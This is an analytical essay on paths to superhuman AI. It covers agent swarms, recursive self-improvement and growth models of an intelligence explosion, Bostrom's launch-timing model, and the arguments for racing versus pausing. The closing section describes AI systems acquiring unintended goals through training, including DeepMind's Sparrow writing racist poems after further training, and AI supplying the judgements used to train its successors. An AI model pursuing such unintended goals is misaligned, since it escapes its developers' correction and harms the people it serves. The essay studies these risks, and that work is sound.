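The philosopher Toby Ord has tried to estimate how quickly the returns from adding agents fall. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 475*, he found that a swarm of four needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance, so it could finish in half the time. Using ten times as many agents improved performance as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. If that ratio held at every scale, a million agents would match one agent with between 729 (3⁶) and 15,625 (5⁶) times as many tokens, which is an enormous total gain but a tiny one per agent. Nobody has tested the rule anywhere near that size, and a job with many ordered steps would reach the limit set by Amdahl's law long before that.

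### Whether this route differs from scaling

Ord regards swarms as a new kind of test-time compute, spread across many agents instead of one long chain of reasoning. On that view, much of this route is a form of scaling. The management scholar Ethan Mollick (2026) reaches a similar position in *The Dot and the Swarm*. He had expected that people would have to design organisations of agents as carefully as they build companies, but newer models learned to organise the work themselves. He counts this as another case of Sutton's bitter lesson.

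This seems right for copies of one model in one company's data centre. The patchwork case is different, because its agents belong to many owners and have different data, tools and permissions. More training can't give a model access to a bank's records. In the patchwork case, general ability could emerge from trade between agents without any company deciding to build it.

### Would general agents win?

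One objection to Drexler's model is that general agents may outcompete specialised services. A general agent that handles a whole project avoids losing information in handovers between services, and it can apply what it learns in one field to another. Customers may also prefer one assistant to a hundred services that they have to combine. The experiments give this objection some support. If teams help least where a single agent is already good, better models will leave fewer tasks on which a team is worth using.

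Recent history supports the same conclusion. In 2019 translation, summarising and programming were mostly jobs for separate systems, and now one model does all three. Four years after the original report, Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* applied the services model to large language models, allowing general models to be the components of a larger system. This keeps the idea that organisation matters but gives up much of what made the original distinctive, because a component that can do almost anything is no longer a narrow service.

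Specialized systems keep an advantage where a small model does a routine job more cheaply, or where a narrow system such as AlphaFold does something a general model can't match. A general agent can delegate tasks to these systems or use them as tools. The likely result is a mixture in which general agents plan and narrow systems do much of the work. Some people would prefer to keep general agents out for safety, but that would take a deliberate policy, because companies are already selling them.

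## AI that improves AI and the argument for a singularity

Designing AI is intellectual work, so an AI system that is good enough at such work could help design its successor. Self-improvement of this kind is the last of the five routes, and most predictions of very sudden change depend on it. It could also speed up the other four, because automated researchers could look for better training methods, trace the wiring of brains or improve the way agents work together.

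### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, set out the argument in 1965. He defined an *ultraintelligent machine* as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but this is not certain, because the cycle of improvement can stall.

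The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the term "singularity" in a 1993 essay, using it to mean a point beyond which people cannot forecast because minds greater than theirs would be making the important decisions. He predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil relied more on trends, arguing in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that each generation of technology helps to build the next, so that computing power grows at least exponentially. He put human-level AI at 2029 and the singularity at 2045. Good's argument does not depend on such a trend, but it assumes that each machine can improve on itself by enough.

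People now use "recursive self-improvement" for claims of very different strength. METR (2026) found that some writers, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, use it whenever AI models help produce better models. The researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback that makes growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic use it only when AI runs the whole process of improving AI by itself. In the loosest sense, recursive self-improvement is already happening. In Favaro and Clark's sense, it could happen without progress speeding up, if AI did all the research but each advance took longer than the last.

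METR's researchers therefore avoid it as a technical term. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) instead uses *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that progress keeps getting faster even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same.

### Chalmers's premises and defeaters

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument its most careful form in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010). He wrote AI for a system at human level, AI+ for one more intelligent than any person, and AI++ for one as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. In outline, the argument runs:

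1. Unless something prevents it, people will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon, unless something prevents it.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon, unless something prevents it.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long, unless something prevents it.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades, so the conclusion could be true even if superintelligence were 150 years away.

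Chalmers calls the things that might prevent each step *defeaters*. They include disasters such as a nuclear war, a lack of resources, active prevention by governments, and disinclination. Both people and AI systems might be disinclined to build a successor because it may not share their aims. A worldwide ban on AI research would be a defeater, so it would not refute the argument. But a defeater has to stop people or machines from using an ability they have. If better systems became too hard to design, one of the premises would be false.

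Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should be able to do it too. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the most detailed philosophical attack on the idea, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. His objections concern how fast its intelligence would grow afterwards.

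The second premise depends on how people reach human-level AI. Chalmers argues that they will probably use an *extendible* method, one they can improve to get a more intelligent result. Having children produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible. Developers can extend neural network training by using more computation or a better algorithm. Brain emulation is a doubtful case, because a perfect copy of a brain could run faster but wouldn't show how to build a better one. Someone who accepts the abstraction barrier could also reject this premise for language models, arguing that the method used to build them can't go beyond human concepts.

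### Thorstad's objections to the growth step

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Chalmers supports it with a *proportionality thesis*, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows a thousandfold after 73 rounds. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

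Chalmers's evidence is that small differences between designers can lead to large differences in what they design. Turing was not vastly more intelligent than an average person, but he helped to invent the computer. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, Chalmers conflates design ability with intelligence. That seems right, because the example shows that a slightly better designer can produce a much better machine, but not that the machine will be better at designing the next one.

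Thorstad also objects that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish go first. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues measured this effect in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020). Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers kept doubling the capacity of their chips about every two years, but by 2014 they needed eighteen times as much research effort as in 1971 to keep up that pace. In medicine, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s.

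Defenders of the singularity argument can accept all of this. Chip makers had to hire more people as the work got harder, whereas an AI system that improves its own software also increases the amount of research it can do. The argument then depends on whether research effort grows faster than difficulty, a condition the growth model below makes precise.

A system with many parts may also improve only as fast as the part that is hardest to improve, which is Thorstad's objection from bottlenecks. Amdahl's law describes the same kind of limit for teams of agents. Cunningham and colleagues call rapid progress that stalls in this way a "growth spurt". Progress resumes if AI can also improve the limiting part. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares research agents to robots that help pick apples but reach only the low branches. In that model, early success is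 a poor guide to how long it will last.

Physical constraints limit hardware in particular. Engineers cannot keep shrinking transistors indefinitely, and each generation of chip factories costs more than the last. Proponents usually reply that AI could first improve software, which needs no new factories. This would avoid the shortage of chips for a while, though software also has limits.

Thorstad's last objection to the growth step is that better hardware brings less than proportionate gains in intelligence. If intelligence had doubled every two years, as hardware did, AI would have become 33 million times as intelligent in fifty years, and it is unclear what that would mean. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, computing power had to grow exponentially to produce steady gains in performance.

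Toby Ord offers a possible answer in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Chess players are ranked by Elo points, and each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. Steady progress in points is therefore exponential progress in odds. Nobody has shown that either scale is the right one for intelligence, which weakens both the objection and predictions that AI will become "a thousand times more intelligent".

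All these points reflect a demand for evidence. Thorstad notes that in one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. He argues that such extraordinary claims need extraordinary support, because many quantities grow explosively for a while and then level off. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population and found that the population would become infinite in November 2026. Population growth has instead slowed since the 1960s, and the world now has a little over 8 billion people.

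In *Rebooting the singularity*, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Forethought's Tom Davidson answer Thorstad and other critics, arguing that the hypothesis deserves more serious attention than it has lately received. A talk abstract, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, argues more modestly that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still change AI's abilities quickly enough to matter for safety. Thorstad's demand is a much weaker objection to that claim, which requires a few years of unusually fast progress rather than growth by many orders of magnitude.

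### A model of the loop

Economists have a standard way to weigh growing effort against growing difficulty. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by efficiency, so that A doubles when the same work needs half as much computation. Let R be research effort. The model is

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help when they work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice the effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, it raises the growth rate by only 41%, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same effort produces half the growth rate each time A doubles.

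With λ = 1, β = 0.8 and a fixed number of human researchers, if the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 20.9 months and the third 36.4. Human research slows down unless the number of researchers keeps growing.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so R is proportional to A. Replacing R with A gives

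growth rate of A = c′ × A^λ × A^(−β) = c′ × A^(λ−β)

where c′ is another constant. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1. The quantity r is the *returns to research*: when cumulative research effort doubles, software quality doubles r times. (This is exact when λ is 1.)

| | λ = 1, β = 0.8 (r = 1.25) | λ = 1, β = 1.25 (r = 0.8) |
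|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 14.3 months |
| Third doubling | 9.1 months | 17.0 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 57.1 months |
| Total for ten doublings | 5.8 years | 24.6 years |
| Total for twenty doublings | 7.2 years | 164 years |
| Total for endless doublings | 7.7 years | no finite total |

In the first case the total never reaches 93 months, so the model predicts a singularity. In the second case AI still does all the research and software still improves, but there is no explosion. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so Thorstad's point about research productivity is not enough by itself to determine which case applies.

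*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses a similar threshold as a "reproduction number", a term from epidemiology for the number that determines whether an epidemic spreads or dies out. On this account, progress becomes self-amplifying when the number exceeds one, not when AI reaches a particular level of intelligence, so Good's ultraintelligent machine is neither necessary nor sufficient for an intelligence explosion.

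Ord points out that this is a model of growing efficiency, not growing intelligence. Twenty doublings would let a company run about a million times as many copies of the same researcher. It could use some of the gain to train more able models instead, but the equation doesn't show how much more able they would be. Cunningham and colleagues add that the loop needs only the abilities that AI research uses. These might improve quickly, along with mathematics and programming, while AI improves slowly at work that is harder to check.

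### Why the acceleration would end

Useful work always requires some computation, so software can't become infinitely efficient. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) allows for this by lowering r a little with every doubling until it reaches zero at a ceiling. If r starts at 1.25, λ is 1, and the ceiling is 20 doublings away (about a millionfold improvement), the doublings take 12, 10.4, 9.4, 8.7, 8.3, 8.3 and 8.7 months, and each one after that takes longer still. Progress accelerates only until software is about 16 times as good as at the start, which is far below the ceiling.

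Forethought guesses that the ceiling is between a million and 10¹⁶ times above the first systems that can automate AI research. Matching the efficiency with which people learn would account for a factor of about 10,000. The rest would have to come from learning more efficiently than people do, and Forethought calls this part of the estimate largely guesswork.

The time each round of improvement takes also limits growth. In the first column of the table, every doubling from the nineteenth onwards takes less than a month, but training a large model can take months. Ord calls the time each round takes the *generation time*, and shows that growth can become infinite only if this time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If every round takes at least a month, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount. The equation doesn't include this limit because it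 treats improvement as continuous.

Ord therefore thinks an explosion is more likely to involve faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity. Progress might start at the speed of human research, accelerate as AI shortens each round of improvement, and then settle into fast exponential growth until it nears a ceiling. If each round took a month and doubled software quality, a year would bring a 4,096-fold improvement.

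A constant speed-up could be dangerous even without an intelligence explosion. If automated research made progress ten times faster and the pace then held steady, each year would bring as much progress as a decade would have without it.

### Estimates of r

When software improves at a steady rate, r equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort, both measured on a logarithmic scale. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs each triple every year, which puts r at the threshold of 1.

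Other estimates of algorithmic progress give higher or lower values of r. With the same growth in inputs, a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency, the highest figure they cite, implies an r of 2.1. For pretraining alone, Gundlach and colleagues found yearly gains of 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest, which imply r values of 0.37 and 0.83.

Bloom's figures for chips allow a similar calculation. If chip capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times. Effort rose eighteen-fold, which is a little over four doublings, so r is about 5. Chips are the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find, yet their capacity grew much faster than the effort put into improving them. But better designs are of no use until factories produce them, so these figures don't show that AI could make chips improve explosively.

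In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson and Daniel Eth found that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every 8 months. The cost of running one had halved about every 3.6 months, partly because hardware became cheaper and profit margins fell. They settled on a halving time of 6 months for both. After comparing this with the growth in the number of researchers, they judged that software was probably improving fast enough for r to exceed 1.

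Forethought's later study puts r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and gives a probability of about 60% that progress would accelerate after full automation. That probability is not an independent finding, because it follows almost directly from the authors' uncertainty about r. The study treats r as equally likely to fall anywhere in the range on a logarithmic scale, and 58% of the range on that scale lies above 1, the threshold for acceleration.

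The study then simulates what happens when AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able systems that think 30 times as fast. This increases research labour 900-fold, but the median estimate is that software progress becomes only 8 times as fast, mainly because the stock of chips for experiments stays the same. The simulation gives about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance for ten years of progress. The study places little confidence in its exact numbers, but its results suggest that an explosion could be very fast and still fall far short of Bostrom's 18-month curve.

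### Does research need more chips?

Researchers need computation to test their ideas. In interviews that Forethought cites, researchers expected progress to be 40% slower if they had a tenth of their computation. In the growth model, this corresponds to research effort that depends on labour to the power 0.78 and computation to the power 0.22. If chips are fixed, the condition for acceleration becomes 0.78 × λ > β. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, the first three doublings now take 12, 12.2 and 12.3 months instead of 12, 10.4 and 9.1, so a fairly small dependence on chips can prevent the explosion. Forethought's median of 1.2 already includes such a correction.

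Using these exponents assumes that extra labour always helps, though by less and less. If instead each experiment needs a fixed amount of computation, a million automated researchers with enough chips for a hundred experiments can run only a hundred. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), measures where an activity lies between these two cases. If the price of labour rises by 1% relative to that of computation, a firm increases its computation per worker by σ%.

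Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the wages, staff numbers and computing costs of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that r be above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas would have to become easier to find. They consider a negative β fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then produce an explosion.

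The two versions of the model gave opposite answers. The first counts the raw amount of computation used for research, and its σ was 2.58, so labour could easily replace chips. The second counts how many experiments a firm could run at the size of its largest models. Computation had become cheaper, but the models had grown so much that each experiment cost more. In this version σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

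The data are too limited to show which version is right. They contain only 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every firm always used a third as much computation for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used nine times as much for experiments as for final training runs. The error would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but such a large disagreement makes that hard to trust. This is a bigger problem for the second version, where a constant ratio means that the number of large experiments never changed. A better test would randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and computation, though this would be expensive.

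Large experiments matter less if small ones can replace them. Gundlach's results cast doubt on this by suggesting that past algorithmic gains were greater on larger models. If so, some of the apparent improvement in software depended on more computation, and estimates of r from years of rapid scaling will overstate r for an explosion on fixed hardware.

### When hardware improves too

Hardware would probably improve too. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models several research sectors in which progress in one speeds up progress in others. Better software can speed up chip design, and better chips can then run more automated software researchers. AI also raises economic output, which pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these loops together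 outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, even if no single loop does.

In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. The result shows how much small contributions from other sectors can add when software alone is close to the threshold. However, this singularity occurs in a model, and the limits on efficiency and generation time also apply to it.

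Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds that each loop could sustain acceleration without the others at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The hardware loops have better odds but are slower, because software can improve in weeks while new chips and factories take much longer. If only the hardware loops are strong enough to sustain acceleration, the explosion would probably unfold over years, giving people more time to notice and respond.

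The result also depends on how the model treats work that only people can do. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an article on the same research, explains that a simple version, which puts the threshold at only 13% of tasks automated, assumes that such work never holds back the rest. If it does, each extra AI worker adds less than the last, and growth trails off unless AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration suggests that the feedback at AI companies is still too weak to sustain acceleration but is getting stronger.

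## The case for building superhuman AI

Supporters of building superhuman AI argue that its benefits would be enormous, that delay would mean deaths it could have prevented, that careless rivals will build it if careful developers don't, and that someone will build it anyway. Some want development to go as fast as possible, while others want to slow down or pause when the technology becomes dangerous. Several of the best-known supporters run companies that would profit from it.

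### Faster science and longer lives

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives the most detailed account of the benefits. He imagines an AI system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He predicts that it would bring about in 5 to 10 years the progress in biology and medicine that would otherwise take 50 to 100.

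The prediction depends on Amodei's estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. One example is CRISPR, a gene-editing technique based on a bacterial immune system. Biologists had known about that system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could be used to edit genes in general. A small number of researchers make most such discoveries, often the same people repeatedly. Amodei infers that a shortage of talent holds the field back, and that far more talent could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold. He doubts that more talent could produce a century of progress in one year, because experiments take time and some depend on the results of earlier ones.

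Amodei expects this progress to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's disease and cure most mental illness. He also thinks it could double the human lifespan to about 150 years. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, but mostly because fewer children died. He acknowledges that slowing ageing is a different problem, and he calls all these predictions guesses.

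Other heads of AI companies make similar claims in less detail. According to Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind foresees "radical abundance" once AI solves problems, such as disease and energy supply, that hold back progress on many others. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects "enormous" gains in quality of life from faster science and higher productivity, as quoted in *Sam Altman envisions the gentle singularity* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025). In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) compare AI to electricity, which changed ordinary life as more people gained access to it. They want to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". OpenAI concedes in *AI progress and recommendations* that the economic transition may be very difficult.

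All these men lead companies that sell AI. Even the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please! calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer" in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*. Amodei says he usually talks about risks partly because AI companies can sound like propagandists when they describe the benefits. A commercial interest doesn't make a forecast wrong, but none of these men would lose money if people believed his forecast and it proved too optimistic.

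Much of the benefit might not require superintelligence. Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, argues that powerful AI tools under human control could cure diseases and speed up science without the same danger. If so, the case for superintelligence should count only the cures it would bring sooner than those tools. Amodei cites AlphaFold, a narrow system, as proof that AI can solve hard problems in biology. But he expects the large gains to come less from better data analysis than from AI that does nearly everything a biologist does, including choosing experiments and inventing methods. That would take general ability, though not necessarily ability beyond that of the best human scientists.

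### Bostrom's argument from the cost of delay

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. He prefers this to the comparison critics often make with Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play roulette is safe, while the patient will eventually die of the disease without surgery. Surgery could kill the patient today, but success would bring many more years of better health. Waiting for a more skilful surgeon may make sense, but the patient can't wait indefinitely.

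His model asks what launch date would give people now alive the longest expected lives. Philosophers call a view that counts only the interests of existing people *person-affecting*. The main inputs are:

- Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. The model turns this into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year.
- After a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. This gives an average of 1,400 more years.
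- After a failed launch, everyone dies at once.

If the only options are to launch superhuman AI now or never, launching gives a longer expected life whenever the chance of success times 1,400 years (the average remaining life if it succeeds) exceeds 40 years (the average without it). That is true for any risk of failure below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, and would fall to 33% if success added only 20 years to the average remaining life.

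A more realistic choice is when to launch. Suppose that safety research reduces the risk of failure by a fixed percentage each year. The best wait, in years, is then

wait = (1/s) × ln[p × (m₀ + s)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of failure if the launch happened today, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The speed of safety progress is s, which is 0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year. For a starting risk of 50%, the calculation runs:

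- 0.5 × (0.025 + 0.105)/(0.025 − 0.0007) = 2.68.
- The natural logarithm of 2.68 is 0.99.
- 0.99/0.105 = 9.4 years.

By then the risk has fallen to 18.6%. An average person has a 79% chance of living until the launch and an 81% chance of surviving it, so the chance of reaching the long life is 64%, compared with 50% for an immediate launch. Expected remaining life rises from 700 years to about 910. Waiting longer would lose more expected years of life to ordinary deaths than the extra safety research would save. With a starting risk of 20%, the best wait is only 8.1 months, and the risk at launch is again 18.6%.

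These waits are probably too short even on Bostrom's own terms. If 170,000 people die each day, about 62 million die each year, or 0.76% of the world's population. The model uses an annual death rate of 2.5% because it spreads deaths evenly over time, although most people alive today will die decades from now. With the real death rate, which rises as people now alive grow older, the best wait at a starting risk of 20% is roughly ten years instead of eight months. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, but this change makes the launch look less urgent.

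### What changes the answer

The best wait before launch is short if safety research makes either no progress or fast progress. With no progress, in the basic model, it is best to launch at once even at a risk of 95%, because waiting gains nothing and a 5% chance of 1,400 years is worth more than 40 years. If the risk starts at 50% and halves every year, the best wait is 3.9 years, compared with 9.4 years in the worked case, because research removes most of the risk sooner.

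Bostrom also changes how the model values years of life. The table shows how long it is best to wait if safety research reduces the risk by 10% a year. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumption | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years count 3% less for each year of delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
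| Life after success is twice as good | no wait | 6.7 years |
| Each extra year of life adds less value than the last | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

A further version of the model assumes that safety research speeds up once developers have a finished system to study. In one example, the system is five years away, and the risk starts at 20% and falls by 5% a year until the system is built. The risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months and 25% for the following year, before progress slows again. Under these assumptions, the best pause before launch is about nine months. If developers could also build the system sooner, the best strategy would be to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom, who sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", would therefore hurry to develop the capability but not to put it into general use.

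Better medicine would favour a longer wait for superintelligence because fewer people would die in the meantime. If treatments for ageing arrived without superintelligence, people could wait decades for a safer launch and still expect to be alive. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader complains that the paper models safety progress in detail but never estimates how likely such treatments are. Bostrom agrees there that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, and suggests that AI short of superintelligence might help produce it. He thereby partly concedes the objection that the choice between superintelligence and stagnation is a false one.

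### Who and what the model leaves out

Bostrom says the paper doesn't support any particular policy. It leaves the question of future generations for later work, and treats the launch as a single event on a date that someone can choose. It also can't show whether a real pause would work as intended. A pause could push development into secret or military projects, or become permanent. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during a pause, making AI progress more abrupt when it ended.

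The restriction to people now alive has drawn the most criticism. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds it striking because Bostrom's earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who could live in the future. Critics in the online discussion imagine a case in which everyone becomes infertile but lives happily until death. Most people would call that a catastrophe, yet a model that counts only the length and quality of existing lives would show no loss.

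Bostrom replies that he regards the person-affecting view as only one part of a more plausible ethical view, and points out that governments spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* defends the focus on living people more firmly. It argues that only short-term effects are predictable enough to guide policy, so people should be very reluctant to accept large harms now for speculative benefits in the far future. The difficulty of predicting long-term effects is a good reason to distrust detailed plans for the next million years. It is a weaker objection to concern about extinction, since anyone can predict that extinction would leave no later generations. It is harder to predict how much a delay would reduce the risk.

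Haggstrom doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for a chance to live to 1,000, and objects that Bostrom ignores consent. The model also omits outcomes worse than death, such as a future in which a few people use AI to dominate everyone else permanently. Including them would make an early launch less attractive, by an amount that depends on how likely and how bad they are.

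### If careful developers stop, will others continue?

A developer that pauses may let a less careful one overtake it. Altman and Pachocki write that the incentives of commercial and national competition are "hard to escape". Lindsay describes an essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts that AGI will bring overwhelming military advantage. If he is right, democracies that hold back could end up at the mercy of governments that don't.

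The researcher Carl Shulman argues in a comment on Sharpe's essay that a country with a comfortable lead can spend time on safety when its systems become dangerous. If American developers were 12 months ahead of China's, they could spend nine months testing a dangerous system and still be first. If they had already paused for nine months earlier on, they would have only three left for testing. Shulman therefore opposes an early pause by the US alone. But he supports an agreement between governments to restrain their companies, much as someone can support nuclear arms treaties without wanting NATO to scrap its weapons unilaterally.

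Others question whether rivals would keep going at the same speed if one country paused. Replying to Shulman, a commenter called Larks describes three other possibilities. The country that keeps going could gain such a large lead that it had more time for safety than anyone has now. It could feel less pressure and pause too. Or it could slow down because it had relied on copying the leader's models and smuggling its chips. Shulman thinks the first two are less likely than a tighter race. He accepts that followers would slow down somewhat, but still expects the gap to shrink.

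Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, which aims to automate work, denies that AI companies are trapped in a race. He thinks they move fast because they judge the benefits to be worth the risk. A company that caused human extinction would kill its own staff and investors, he argues, unlike a factory that pollutes a river and leaves others to suffer. His argument addresses the risk of extinction better than it addresses the rewards of winning. The winning company or country might gain money and power that it would not share, while everyone would bear the risk. Each could therefore take a bigger gamble than it would if it had no rivals.

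Talk of a race also benefits some of the people who spread it. Lindsay, who studies technology and war, notes that defence contractors benefit when officials fear a Chinese victory, and that AI companies benefit from excitement about superintelligence. The race may still be real, but anyone who uses it to justify moving fast should show that the rival would not slow down in return, and should be willing to accept an agreement if one became possible. Altman and Pachocki say they want an international organisation that can slow development when necessary, so even they see competition as partly a problem for governments to solve.

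### Is superhuman AI inevitable?

Amodei wrote in 2024 that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable" because powerful market forces drive it. He used this to argue that people can do more good by working on the risks, which they can still change, not that development should go faster. According to Haggstrom, Amodei still insisted on pushing forward with AI capabilities in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. In November 2026, however, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model.

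"Inevitable" could mean that someone will build superhuman AI eventually, or that nobody can affect when it happens. Only the second meaning would make restraint pointless. That meaning also conflicts with Bostrom's argument, because calculating the best launch date is useless if nobody can change it.

Sharpe points to technologies that people have held back, including biological weapons, nuclear tests and human cloning. Amodei's essay gives more examples, but he uses them to show how society can waste good inventions. He thinks regulation or misplaced fears greatly reduced the impact of nuclear power, supersonic flight and lifts. These technologies worked and had paying customers, so market forces do not always overcome resistance to a technology.

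None of the precedents matches AI closely. Human cloning never promised its developers enormous profits. The nuclear powers accepted limits on testing after they had the bomb, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Sharpe accepts that an agreement on AI would be harder to verify and the incentives to break it would be stronger. Nuclear power may be the nearest comparison, since it offered profit and strategic value. Some countries restricted it or gave it up while others kept building, which slowed its spread without ending it. Similar restraint could delay superhuman AI, but a single country that continued might still build it.

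## The case for stopping, slowing or building narrower AI

The argument for not building superintelligence yet, meaning AI far more capable than people, has three premises: nobody yet knows how to make such a system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, a serious failure could not be undone, and people are able to refrain from building it. If all three are true, nobody should build superintelligence until researchers know how to make it reliably pursue those goals.

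The best-known case for stopping is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. The title states their conclusion. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, is less certain. In his 2026 TIME essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% and calls for a pause now. His estimate is rough and reflects basic disagreements about AI that he expects to stay unsettled until it is too late to change course.

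### Giving an AI system the right goals

Yudkowsky and Soares also helped to write a shorter statement of the argument, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). It argues that a superintelligence would very likely act as though it had goals, and that these would very likely be the wrong ones. To complete long tasks, a system has to keep working towards an outcome when something gets in the way, and training rewards systems that do. Having goals in this sense doesn't require feelings or desires.

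The goals may be wrong because training rewards behaviour regardless of the goals that produce it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favoured people who had more surviving children. One result was a taste for sugar, which led our ancestors to food with plenty of energy. People have since become clever enough to make sweeteners that contain almost no energy, so they can now satisfy the taste without getting the energy that made it useful.

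Irving recalls a smaller case at DeepMind, where researchers had trained a chatbot called Sparrow to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. After they trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions politely but would readily write racist poems. He expects a bigger change once AI passes human ability. At present, people can usually judge a model's work and correct it. Once AI is more capable than people, AI systems would increasingly supply the judgements used to train their successors, and existing experiments can't show how well that would go.

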